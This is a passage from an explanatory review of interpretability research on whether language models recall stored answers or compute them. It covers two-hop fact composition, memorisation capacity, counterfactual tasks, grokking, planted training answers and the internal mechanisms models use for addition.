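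Balesni and colleagues tried to help the models in two ways, and both failed. If layer order were the only obstacle, and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. They therefore trained Llama to store the first fact of each pair in the lower layers and the second in higher ones. Accuracy stayed at chance, which suggests that the explanation in *Hopping Too Late* is incomplete. They also trained the model to form the middle term at a particular layer, but it learned to do this only for the training questions, not for new ones.

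Putting both facts in the same training document did raise accuracy. But "Showing" then appears shortly after "Russ", so the model can learn to connect the two without using Hay. This setup deliberately recreates the shortcut from the "Imagine" and Yoko Ono example.

The clearest positive result came from two-hop questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts like "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala" and then asked questions like who created her favourite programming language. The model knew more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. No text had connected this person with the creator of Scala, so the model can't have stored the answer. If it had combined every pair of facts it knew, its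 accuracy would have been about 64 per cent, so it combined roughly a third of them.

Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts can't explain this result, but the names make one possible. "Virtanen" is a common Finnish surname, and one of their examples gives her country of birth as Finland. The experiments with invented people by Saynova and colleagues showed that a model may guess a country from the sound of a name. But no surname reveals a favourite programming language, so the experiment is still good evidence that a model can join two facts. It complements the Dallas swap, which shows that the model uses a middle term but can't rule out that the model had seen the whole sentence before.

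It is less clear why the models could join an invented fact to a real one but not two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the failures. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal states for these roles may be so different that the output of the first lookup does not work as the input of the second. Writing the steps down solves this, because the model then reads the word it just produced as an input. Perhaps the model can look up a real fact, like the creator of Scala, from a wider range of inputs because it has seen that fact in many kinds of text.

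### Results from 2026

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this explanation with tests of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 books and other works whose authors the model had learned. At the end of a phrase like "was written by", the logit lens placed the author among the ten highest-scoring tokens for 78 per cent of the works. In two-hop prompts of the form "The person who wrote X died in", it did so at the position of the middle term for at most 0.1 per cent of works at any layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the state at that position with the model's state from reading the author's name raised accuracy from 27 to 39 per cent.

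The model still got 27 per cent right beforehand, even though the logit lens almost never found the author. It may have used shortcuts, or it may have represented the author in a form the logit lens can't detect, as Biran and colleagues found in early layers.

The same work found that changing how the model stores a fact can let it use that fact in longer questions. Accuracy on questions that relied on the rewritten fact rose from 75 to 89 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57. But rewriting 120 facts of one type barely changed the model's performance on other facts of that type. Whether the model can join two facts seems to depend on how it has stored those particular facts, so one successful swap is weak evidence about the next question. To check for shortcuts, the experimenters replaced the first term with one that had a different middle term. The model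 kept its old answer on 7.9 per cent of questions, so it must have ignored the first term in those cases. The check can't detect a direct link from the first term to the answer, because replacing the first term would change that answer too.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models from scratch on an artificial corpus and tested them on two-hop questions whose middle term had never occurred in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built networks that run through their layers twice and pass the middle term to the second run in the form of an input token. Two of the three versions answered nearly all of these questions when trained only to predict the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the new networks improved and then got worse. They failed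 at the second hop, although they still retained both facts.

Larger models do better, but joining facts from memory remains hard for them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off, using chains of facts that each model knew individually. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, but at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops. A four-hop question needs three joins. If each join succeeded independently 64 per cent of the time, the models would get 26 per cent of four-hop questions right (0.64³), more than twice the actual figure. The models may have too few layers to complete all the joins, or shortcuts may help with two hops and become rarer as the first term and the answer get further apart.

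The models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts. *ImplicitHop* gave them chains under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations. For up to three hops, all three models were right at least 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for picking one of the 17 final names at random. Since the names were invented, the models had to follow the chain in the prompt. At six hops, one model fell to 29 per cent and the others to chance. With real names, accuracy at six hops was 36 to 71 per cent, but the models may have combined the prompt with what they remembered, or guessed which answer went with the first term.

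Other recent results depend heavily on the model and the task. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably track data over five or six hops without written reasoning, which is closer to *ImplicitHop*'s results for facts in the prompt than to its results for memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens. The models read the birth years of three people and three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better than guessing, with about 50 per cent correct compared with the third expected by chance, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Even large models had trouble when *ImplicitHop* presented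 the facts as a network of connected points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron almost always named a neighbour of the starting point correctly, but named a point two steps away correctly only 9 to 40 per cent of the time.

### A direction for reasoning

Tracing a middle term takes a lot of work for each question. It would be much easier if a model had a general state for reasoning and another for recall, which an investigator could read off before the answer appears. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found something like this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed

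r = (average of h over reasoning questions) − (average of h over memory questions)

where h is the residual stream at the last token of the question, in a given layer. A question that lies further along r should involve more reasoning. They had GPT-4o score questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between these scores and the position along r was 0.84.

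Any two sets of questions give a direction, because their averages differ. Questions about France and questions about Japan would give one too, but it wouldn't show that the model has a separate way of processing questions about France. Hong and colleagues counted all the questions from two collections of mathematical word problems as reasoning, and all those from a set of factual questions as memory. The direction may therefore represent the kind of question, or the kind of answer that is about to follow, such as a calculation or a name. The high correlation with GPT-4o's scores doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4o also scored the questions, not how Llama answered them.

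Hong and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction r to the residual stream. A positive multiple raised Gemma 2 9B's score on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent, though Mistral 7B gained only 0.9 points. A negative multiple improved most results on memory questions. This shows that r affects the models' answers, but a direction that represented what kind of answer to write could have the same effects.

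Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same kind of question. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Symbolic varies the numbers and other details in 100 of them. Suppressing r lowered accuracy more on the varied problems than on the originals, and a slight suppression even improved results on the originals. They infer that the models had memorised some of the original problems. Since both sets contain the same kind of problem, the type of question can't easily explain the difference. But the varied problems may simply be harder, and a model's answers are easier to disrupt when its confidence in them is lower. Adding random vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

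A sharper test would use questions for which we already know how the model reaches the answer. The semi-invented questions of Balesni and colleagues can only be answered correctly by combining two facts. An investigator could compare them with one-hop questions that have the same answers and similar wording, such as "Who created Scala?" If r separated the two groups, it would be tracking a difference in processing, although the investigator would still need to control for question length.

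### Layers for recall and layers for reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about layers. According to the abstract, early and middle layers in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models mainly support recall, and deeper layers support reasoning. But the experiments described in the paper all use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work.

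Their own results don't fit the claim well. Of the model's 28 layers, 15 consistently favoured recall prompts, including layers 17, 19 and 25, while only three consistently favoured reasoning prompts, and two of these were layers 1 and 2. Disabling the components they had linked to recall lowered accuracy on recall by 15 per cent and hardly affected reasoning, and disabling those linked to reasoning showed the reverse pattern. With 30 prompts of each type, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions.

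The recall and reasoning prompts also differ in ways other than the processing they require. One of the recall examples is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning example states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and then asks which continent Paris is in. It is longer, it supplies the facts, and a model could answer it from memory without combining them. Other reasoning prompts are puzzles about sentences in Chickasaw, an indigenous American language. Layers that respond differently to the two kinds of prompt may be responding to length or language.

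Two-hop questions are a problem for any simple division of this kind. In *Hopping Too Late*, the models seemed to recall the performer of "Imagine" in early layers and his spouse in later ones. Both steps retrieve a stored fact, so a layer that Fartale and colleagues would assign to reasoning may be doing the second lookup.

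## Whether the model can answer cases it cannot have stored

Finding an intermediate result or a direction for reasoning requires looking inside the network and knowing what to look for, but another argument uses only the model's answers. If a model reliably gives right answers that it can't have stored, it must have worked them out, whatever its internals look like. A model that correctly adds random pairs of ten-digit numbers would count as computing even if one attention head alone ranked each digit first, each digit scored far above the alternatives, and nobody could find a carried 1 in the network.

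An investigator can rule out storage by using a task with more cases than the weights can hold or by leaving the tested answers out of the training data.

### How large a table a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on random strings. The models had the GPT-2 design and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, or weights. Each string contained 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits to specify. Random strings share no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing something about them. For N strings, the amount stored is

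M = 704N − (bits still needed to specify the strings, given the model's predictions)

As N grew, M rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the information. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter with a different method.

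At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits. A table of sums needs one entry for each ordered pair of numbers, and each entry takes log₂ S bits, where S is the number of possible sums.

| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits per sum | Bits for the table | Share of 3.6 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 7.5 | 61,000 | 0.002 per cent |
| 4 | 81 million | 14.1 | 1.1 billion | 32 per cent |
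| 5 | 8.1 billion | 17.5 | 141 billion | 39 times |
| 10 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 34.1 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 770 billion times |

So a billion-parameter model could store every four-digit sum but not every five-digit one. A trillion-parameter model could store the five-digit sums too, but not the six-digit ones, which need about 17 trillion bits. For ten-digit numbers, the exact capacity hardly matters, because a billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 billion bits, and the table would need more than 10²¹ even if it listed each pair in only one order. A model could shrink the table much further by using regularities, such as the fact that raising one number by 1 raises the sum by 1, but it would then need a procedure to work out the entries it hadn't stored.

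A model could pass a test by storing only the sums on it, not the whole table. In 3.6 billion bits it could store about 106 million ten-digit sums, or one pair in 770 billion. If an investigator draws 1,000 pairs at random, the chance that the model has stored even one of them is about one in 770 million. The training text also limits how many sums the model could have seen. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if every token had been a complete ten-digit sum, the text would have covered fewer than one pair in 5 million. Neither calculation applies to questions from a textbook or a published benchmark, which may be in the training text.

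The count rules out only a single table with an entry for every pair of numbers. A table for one column of an addition needs 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1, and a model could apply it column by column to numbers of any length. So the count can't show which procedure a model uses, or how much of that procedure is recall.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

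For most tasks, nobody can count the cases so neatly, and outsiders seldom know what a commercial model trained on. Researchers have therefore changed the rules of familiar tasks so that remembered answers become wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked models, for example, to add in base 9, run programs in a version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The sum 36 + 58 is 94 in base 10 but 105 in base 9, because 6 + 8 makes one nine with 5 left over, and 3 + 5 plus the carried 1 makes one nine with nothing left over.

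GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but also rely on narrow methods that don't transfer. The size of the drop is little evidence about current models, which are several generations newer, but the problem of how to interpret a drop is still unresolved.

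Wu and colleagues' test measures how general a model's method is, so a drop in accuracy does not show whether the model used a stored table or a procedure. A model that had learned column addition only for base 10 would answer 94 instead of 105 to a problem in base 9, but it would have computed the 94.

The changed task may also be harder. Wu and colleagues chose bases close to 10 to keep the difficulty similar, and they checked whether the models understood the new rule, for example by asking for the next number in base 9. But people who add fluently in base 10 also make more mistakes in base 9, even when they understand it. Suppose a model has stored no sums in either base, and gets each column right 99 per cent of the time in base 10 and 90 per cent of the time in base 9. Its accuracy on ten-column sums would be about 90 per cent in base 10 and 35 per cent in base 9.

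A model that succeeds on a changed task may still have stored the answers. There are only 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so a model could easily store all their sums. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so some sums in those bases probably occur in the training text. Wu and colleagues say they did not try to guarantee that the changed tasks were new to the models.

### Knights and knaves

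A small edit to a knights-and-knaves puzzle can make a stored answer wrong while leaving the puzzle about as hard as before. Each person in the puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. If Ann says that Bob is a knave and Bob says that they are both knights, then Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says that at least one of them is a knave, then Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight.

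Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a program that generates such puzzles, edits them and solves the edited versions. They estimate that it can produce about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight people, far too many to store. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of one size, then edited the training puzzles and computed

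memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the edit) / all puzzles

GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score was around 50 per cent.

An unreliable procedure would also produce a positive score. If a model solves any given puzzle with probability q, whether or not it has seen the puzzle before, the chance that it solves the original and fails the edited version is q(1 − q). This is never more than 25 per cent, so unreliability alone can't explain a score of 50 if the two versions are equally hard. The models also scored higher on training puzzles than on new ones. Both results suggest that they had stored something about the training puzzles.

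When Xie and colleagues swapped the definitions, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the models may have ignored the new definitions because knights usually stand for honesty. If so, the models misread the puzzle, and the low accuracy is weak evidence about whether they could solve it.

The same fine-tuning, on puzzles of one size, usually also improved the models' accuracy on other sizes, including larger ones, even when the training data gave answers without reasoning. As Llama's memorisation score rose during training, the model failed the edited versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. A model can therefore store answers to puzzles it has seen and also have a method for solving others. The memorisation score describes a whole set of puzzles, so it can't show whether the model recalled a particular answer or worked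 it out.

OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better without fine-tuning. It solved 86 per cent of eight-person puzzles, while the best of the other models solved 11 per cent. It also solved 67 per cent of puzzles with 18 people, each with 262,144 possible answers. Guessing can't explain that, and there are too many possible puzzles to store all their answers in a table. But o1 could write down intermediate steps and read them again, so its success doesn't show how much the network can compute in a single prediction.

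### Networks whose training data is known

An investigator who trains a small network from scratch can leave out some answers and be sure they were not in its training data. Many such experiments use modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For p = 113 there are 12,656 questions, few enough for a network to store. But they trained each network on only half of them, so it could not have stored the answers to the rest.

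Such networks often answer every training question long before they can answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye cite work on modular addition by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), who traced how a general method formed inside a network before its accuracy on new questions improved. The method treats each number as an angle. Angles start again after a full turn, just as remainders start again after p, so a network can add two numbers by adding their angles. It can then score each candidate answer c by

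score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. With p = 113 and only k = 1, the neighbouring numbers would score 0.998, so a single term barely separates them from the right answer. Terms with other values of k widen the gap.

For a while, a network can contain much of a general method and still fail on new questions, because stored answers dominate its output. Someone who tested it at that stage would wrongly conclude that it had only stored answers. This is a stronger reason not to infer lookup from failure than the possibility that the new questions are harder, because the network later gets the same kind of question right.

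Having room for a table also doesn't show that a network uses one. Song and Ye measured capacity with random answers and got about 0.785 bits per parameter, much less than Morris and colleagues found in their models. At that rate, a network would need roughly 55,000 parameters to store the training half for p = 113, which takes about 43,000 bits. Yet networks with more than enough room to store their training data often learned to answer new questions with no delay, and only larger networks consistently memorised first.

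Song and Ye's explanation is that, as networks get larger, the time they need to fit random answers falls faster than the time they need to learn division, so above a certain size they memorise first. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which delays became consistent, although it was typically about 48 per cent larger.

Networks like these could help to test the other proposed signs of lookup, and a sign that failed on them would be hard to trust in a language model. A network that has learned random answers must have stored them, while a network that divides correctly on new questions can't have stored those answers. The two networks can share a design and a set of tokens, and an investigator can match their answers for confidence. If readability is a sign of lookup, Scott's readout multiplicity, the number of leading components that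 rank the answer first on their own, should then be higher for the random answers. The investigator could also compare margins, but before matching the answers for confidence.

Knowing a model's training data can also improve the coverage test, which checks whether the answer appears in a reference corpus. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text with duplicates removed. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, so a match with the training text was not evidence that the model had stored the passage.

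Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, turn this comparison into a measure for a single string. They train one model with the string and another without it, and record each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the string. The score is

(lowest loss without the string − loss with it) / lowest loss without the string

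If the loss never falls below 0.8 without the string but reaches 0.2 with it, the score is 0.75. A string counts as memorised only when the score is above zero, so a model that can count to 1,000 from general knowledge is not treated as having memorised the sequence.

The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings count as memorised. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most common string came first, at epoch 6 (the sixth pass through the data), and the rarest came last, at epoch 12. When they instead compared the model with one that had not seen the string, the rarest came first, because the model had already learned from the other strings most of what it needed to predict the most common one. This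 comparison strictly requires a new training run for every string, so Ghosh and colleagues use unseen strings of similar frequency as stand-ins.

### Wrong answers planted in the training data

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, planted wrong answers in the training data so that they could be sure when a model had stored one. They trained small transformers on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, and in 5 per cent of the sums they replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit. For example, one line reads 3012 + 2473 = 7143, although the true sum is 5485. No method of addition gives 7143, so a network that gives it must have stored it. Most matches between a model's answer and its training text don't prove storage in this way.

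They did the same with two-hop questions about invented people. Answering "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" requires two facts, that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. For some questions, the training data gave a random person as the answer instead of the correct one.

By the end of training, the networks were almost perfect on the planted answers, the ordinary training answers and new questions. Earlier in training, the addition network gave the true sums even for questions that had planted answers. It had never seen those true sums, so it must have computed them. It switched to the planted answers later.

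Traces of the true answer remained after the switch. When Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer, one layer before the end, it gave the true digit about 50 per cent of the time and the planted digit about 10 per cent. At the last layer it gave the planted digit almost every time. The 50 per cent figure may reflect an unfinished sum, because adding the two leading digits without checking for a carried 1 would also be right about half the time. In a clearer, behavioural test, Du and colleagues supplied the true first digit, and the network wrote the rest of the true sum almost perfectly.

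Du and colleagues also looked for the change that made the network give a planted answer. For 3536 + 4028, the planted answer was 6108 and the true answer was 7564. The most influential neuron's activity on this sum fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its responses to other sums kept their broad pattern. When they restored the MLP neurons' activity from before memorisation, the network lost most of its ability to give planted answers but still added new numbers correctly.

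These findings complicate the test based on intermediate results. Du and colleagues removed the information about the middle person, such as Drew, from the network's internal states. This made the planted answers less likely, though it hurt correct answers to new questions more. A planted answer is random, so it can't be worked out from Drew's identity. The network must have learned to use Drew as one of several cues for recalling it. An answer can therefore depend on an intermediate result and still come from memory.

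Swapping the middle person for another might not solve the problem. If the swap disrupted the stored association, the network could fall back on the general method and name the new mentor's crush. The answer would then change to match the new middle person, just as "Austin" changed to "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment, even though the original answer had been stored.

Whether stored or computed answers survive damage better depends on what the investigator disturbs. In the two-hop network, disabling important attention heads did less harm to planted answers than to computed ones, consistent with the idea that stored answers are more robust. But in the addition network, restoring the earlier activity of the MLP neurons did more harm to the planted answers.

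Disabling heads had a mild effect, so Du and colleagues conclude that the planted answers do not come from a lookup mechanism, by which they mean one that fails if any part of its key is missing. The answers are still looked up in the sense used here, because each one is a separate stored item that doesn't help the model answer any other question. Each is stored across many parts of the network, which is one more reason not to expect stored answers to be readable in a single component.

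Du and colleagues found the same two stages on sums in a network they trained from scratch with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B. However, all their planted answers are exceptions to a rule that the network had already learned. A country's capital doesn't follow from a rule, so a network that recalls one has no right answer to compute first, and ordinary factual recall may work differently.

### Right answers by an unexpected route

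Success on new cases shows that a model has some procedure, which may not be the one the investigator had in mind. In Du and colleagues' sums, for example, both numbers begin with a digit from 1 to 4, so a table of the 16 possible pairs of leading digits gives the first digit of a new sum about half the time. A second table, of the 100 possible pairs of next digits, usually determines whether a 1 carries over and raises the figure to about 95 per cent. An investigator who scored only the first digit could mistake these two tables for full addition. The networks' near-perfect results require slightly more than the tables, but a less strict test would not have shown the difference.

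Questions that seem to require two steps can have a similar weakness. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, 2026) trained one-layer transformers on artificial facts, each linking two of ten entities by a named relation. The networks first learned the training facts, then answered two-step questions left out of training, and later matched these entities with their counterparts in a second group.

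The networks may be able to answer the two-step questions without joining facts. In the default set-up, the 90 links draw their relations at random from 10,000, so almost every relation belongs to only one link. The last relation in a question therefore usually determines the answer, and a table with 90 entries would be enough to pass. This shortcut may not be the whole explanation, because Minegishi and colleagues report similar results with only 100 relations, when more links share one. They could rule it out by reusing each relation for many links, so that the answer always depends on the middle term.

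Some researchers infer general knowledge without testing new cases at all, from the order in which a model learns. Jian and Manning reported in 2026 that GPT-2 small began to treat verbs like "give" and "sell" differently from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish the verbs within each class. They took this as a sign that the model learns abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. Their simulated learner keeps a separate table for each verb, counts which tokens follow it, and estimates the probability of token t as

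P(t) = (c_t + k) / (n + kV)

Here c_t is the number of times t has followed the verb, n is the number of tokens observed after the verb, and V is the vocabulary size, 1,000. The larger the constant k, the less the observed counts change the learner's probabilities. If a token has followed a verb 3 times out of 10, the learner gives it a probability of 15 per cent when k is 0.01, but only 0.4 per cent when k is 1.

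When k was 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98 per cent of runs. When k was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70 per cent of runs and differences between individual verbs in 17 per cent. In every run the learner stored counts only for individual verbs, so the order depended on how strongly it reacted to each observation.

The reason is that Jian and Manning use different criteria for the two milestones. They count a class difference once at least a tenth of the verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are, but they count individual differences only once their average passes a fixed size. A large k shrinks all the distances, so it delays the second milestone much more than the first.

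Houghton and Kapatsinski used artificial word frequencies and simple counting models, so their result doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks abstractions. Nor does it weaken the argument from new cases, because their learner would fail such a test. For a verb absent from its training data, the formula gives every token the same probability, k/(kV), or one in 1,000.

A learner that compares new cases with stored examples would be harder to classify. Some linguists hold that people handle a new word by comparing it with words they have stored, without using a general rule. A model that worked this way could succeed on words it had never seen. Its comparison step would count as a procedure because it applies to any word, but all the information the step used would come from stored examples.

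## The view that lookup and computation are not opposites

A model that handles a new word by comparing it with stored ones combines recall with a procedure, as does a child who adds in columns. A calculator's adding circuit also combines them. An eight-entry table describes each of its steps, giving the output digit and the carry for every combination of two binary digits and an incoming carry. Retrieval also takes some processing, if only to recognise the same question in different words.

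A sceptic can conclude that there may be no single answer to whether a model looked something up or computed it. If every procedure consists of small lookups, a model that adds is also looking things up, and the answer depends on which stage the investigator examines. This would explain why the proposed signs of lookup so often disagree, as coverage and readability do in Scott's results. Addition is a good test of this view because several research groups have traced how language models do it.

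### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", using the same kind of substitute features as in the Dallas case. To see what each feature responded to, they plotted its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears there as a regular grid of dots, and a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band.

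They found two paths that run in parallel:

- On the path for rough size, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for sums near 92.
- On the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. This works without carrying a 1 because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so a rough total less than 5 away from the right answer always identifies it. If the rough total had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so when this method fails, the answer should often be off by exactly 10.

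When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the same features as before had produced the 95 in that conversation, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of its method. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process.

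Addition is a strong example for the sceptic, because Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature and say that Claude has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. But a model can store much less if it combines small tables. One simple design divides the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five and stores a rough total for each pair of groups, which is the sum of their middle numbers. Each middle number is at most 2 away from any number in its group, so the rough total is at most 4 away from the right answer. The last digit then identifies the exact answer, so 400 rough totals and a table of 100 last digits are enough for every sum.

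| What the system stores | Entries | Sums it can answer | Sums that use each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sum separately | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Rough totals and last digits | 500 | 10,000 | 25 or 100 |
| One column, with and without a carried 1 | 200 | sums of any length | no limit |

All three systems use tables, but only in the top row does an entry contain the answer to a whole sum.

Claude seems to reuse its entries. The feature for 6 and 9 also responds to astronomical measurements where the next number should end in 5, and to citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, so the last digit of the year comes from 6 + 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead of 1995. The feature affected the prediction mostly through the features for sums and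 only weakly directly.

Claude can also use a looked-up result as a step towards another answer. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but features that recognise the type of expression lead Claude to multiply 9 by 3 and answer 27. As with the Dallas example, this is a success that the team chose to publish.

### Many rules at once

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, using numbers that each model reads as single tokens. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5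 per cent, were enough to get the answers right.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. When the model subtracts 68 from 226, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but several raise its logit slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a bag of heuristics. In Scott's terms, the answer is emergent, like "Italy" for the Colosseum.

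They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. This figure is less precise than it sounds, because they chose the types by looking at the neurons and counted a match when about 60 per cent of the problems overlapped. Their ablations are better evidence. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on the problems that rule covers, and by less on other problems. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero, while disabling randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

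Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules as memorised but deny that the model memorises arithmetic. These claims are compatible because each memorised rule covers many problems. The bag of heuristics is a procedure by the definition used here, although an unreliable one. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently, since human methods depend on separating the digits.

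### Adding by turning

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do use an algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. They found that they could approximate a model's internal state for a number a by multiplying a fixed matrix by

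B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the position repeats every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, for example, 36 and 56 are at the same point because they have the same last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

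To add two numbers, the model would add their angles. This is the method that Nanda, Chan and colleagues found in networks trained on remainders, and it is known as the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, in fractions of a turn, it gives:

| T | 36 | 59 | Total, without full turns | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | it is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | it is divisible by 5 |
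| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | its last two digits are about 95 |

The circle for T = 100 would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but consecutive numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The smaller circles help separate neighbouring numbers, and the steadily growing entry separates 95 from 195.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on it, and replaced the state for the new number with the helix approximation of the original number's state. They then measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 3.09 for an approximation using powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not work.

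They also found that the helix for a + b is a good approximation of the state at the last position. This is some evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but it is less compelling than they take it to be, because a model that represents every number as a helix would represent 95 this way even if it had retrieved 95 from a table of sums. The important step is how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b. For GPT-J, they place this step mostly in the MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18. They also used helices to model the outputs of influential components and the inputs of individual neurons.

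### Whether the accounts conflict

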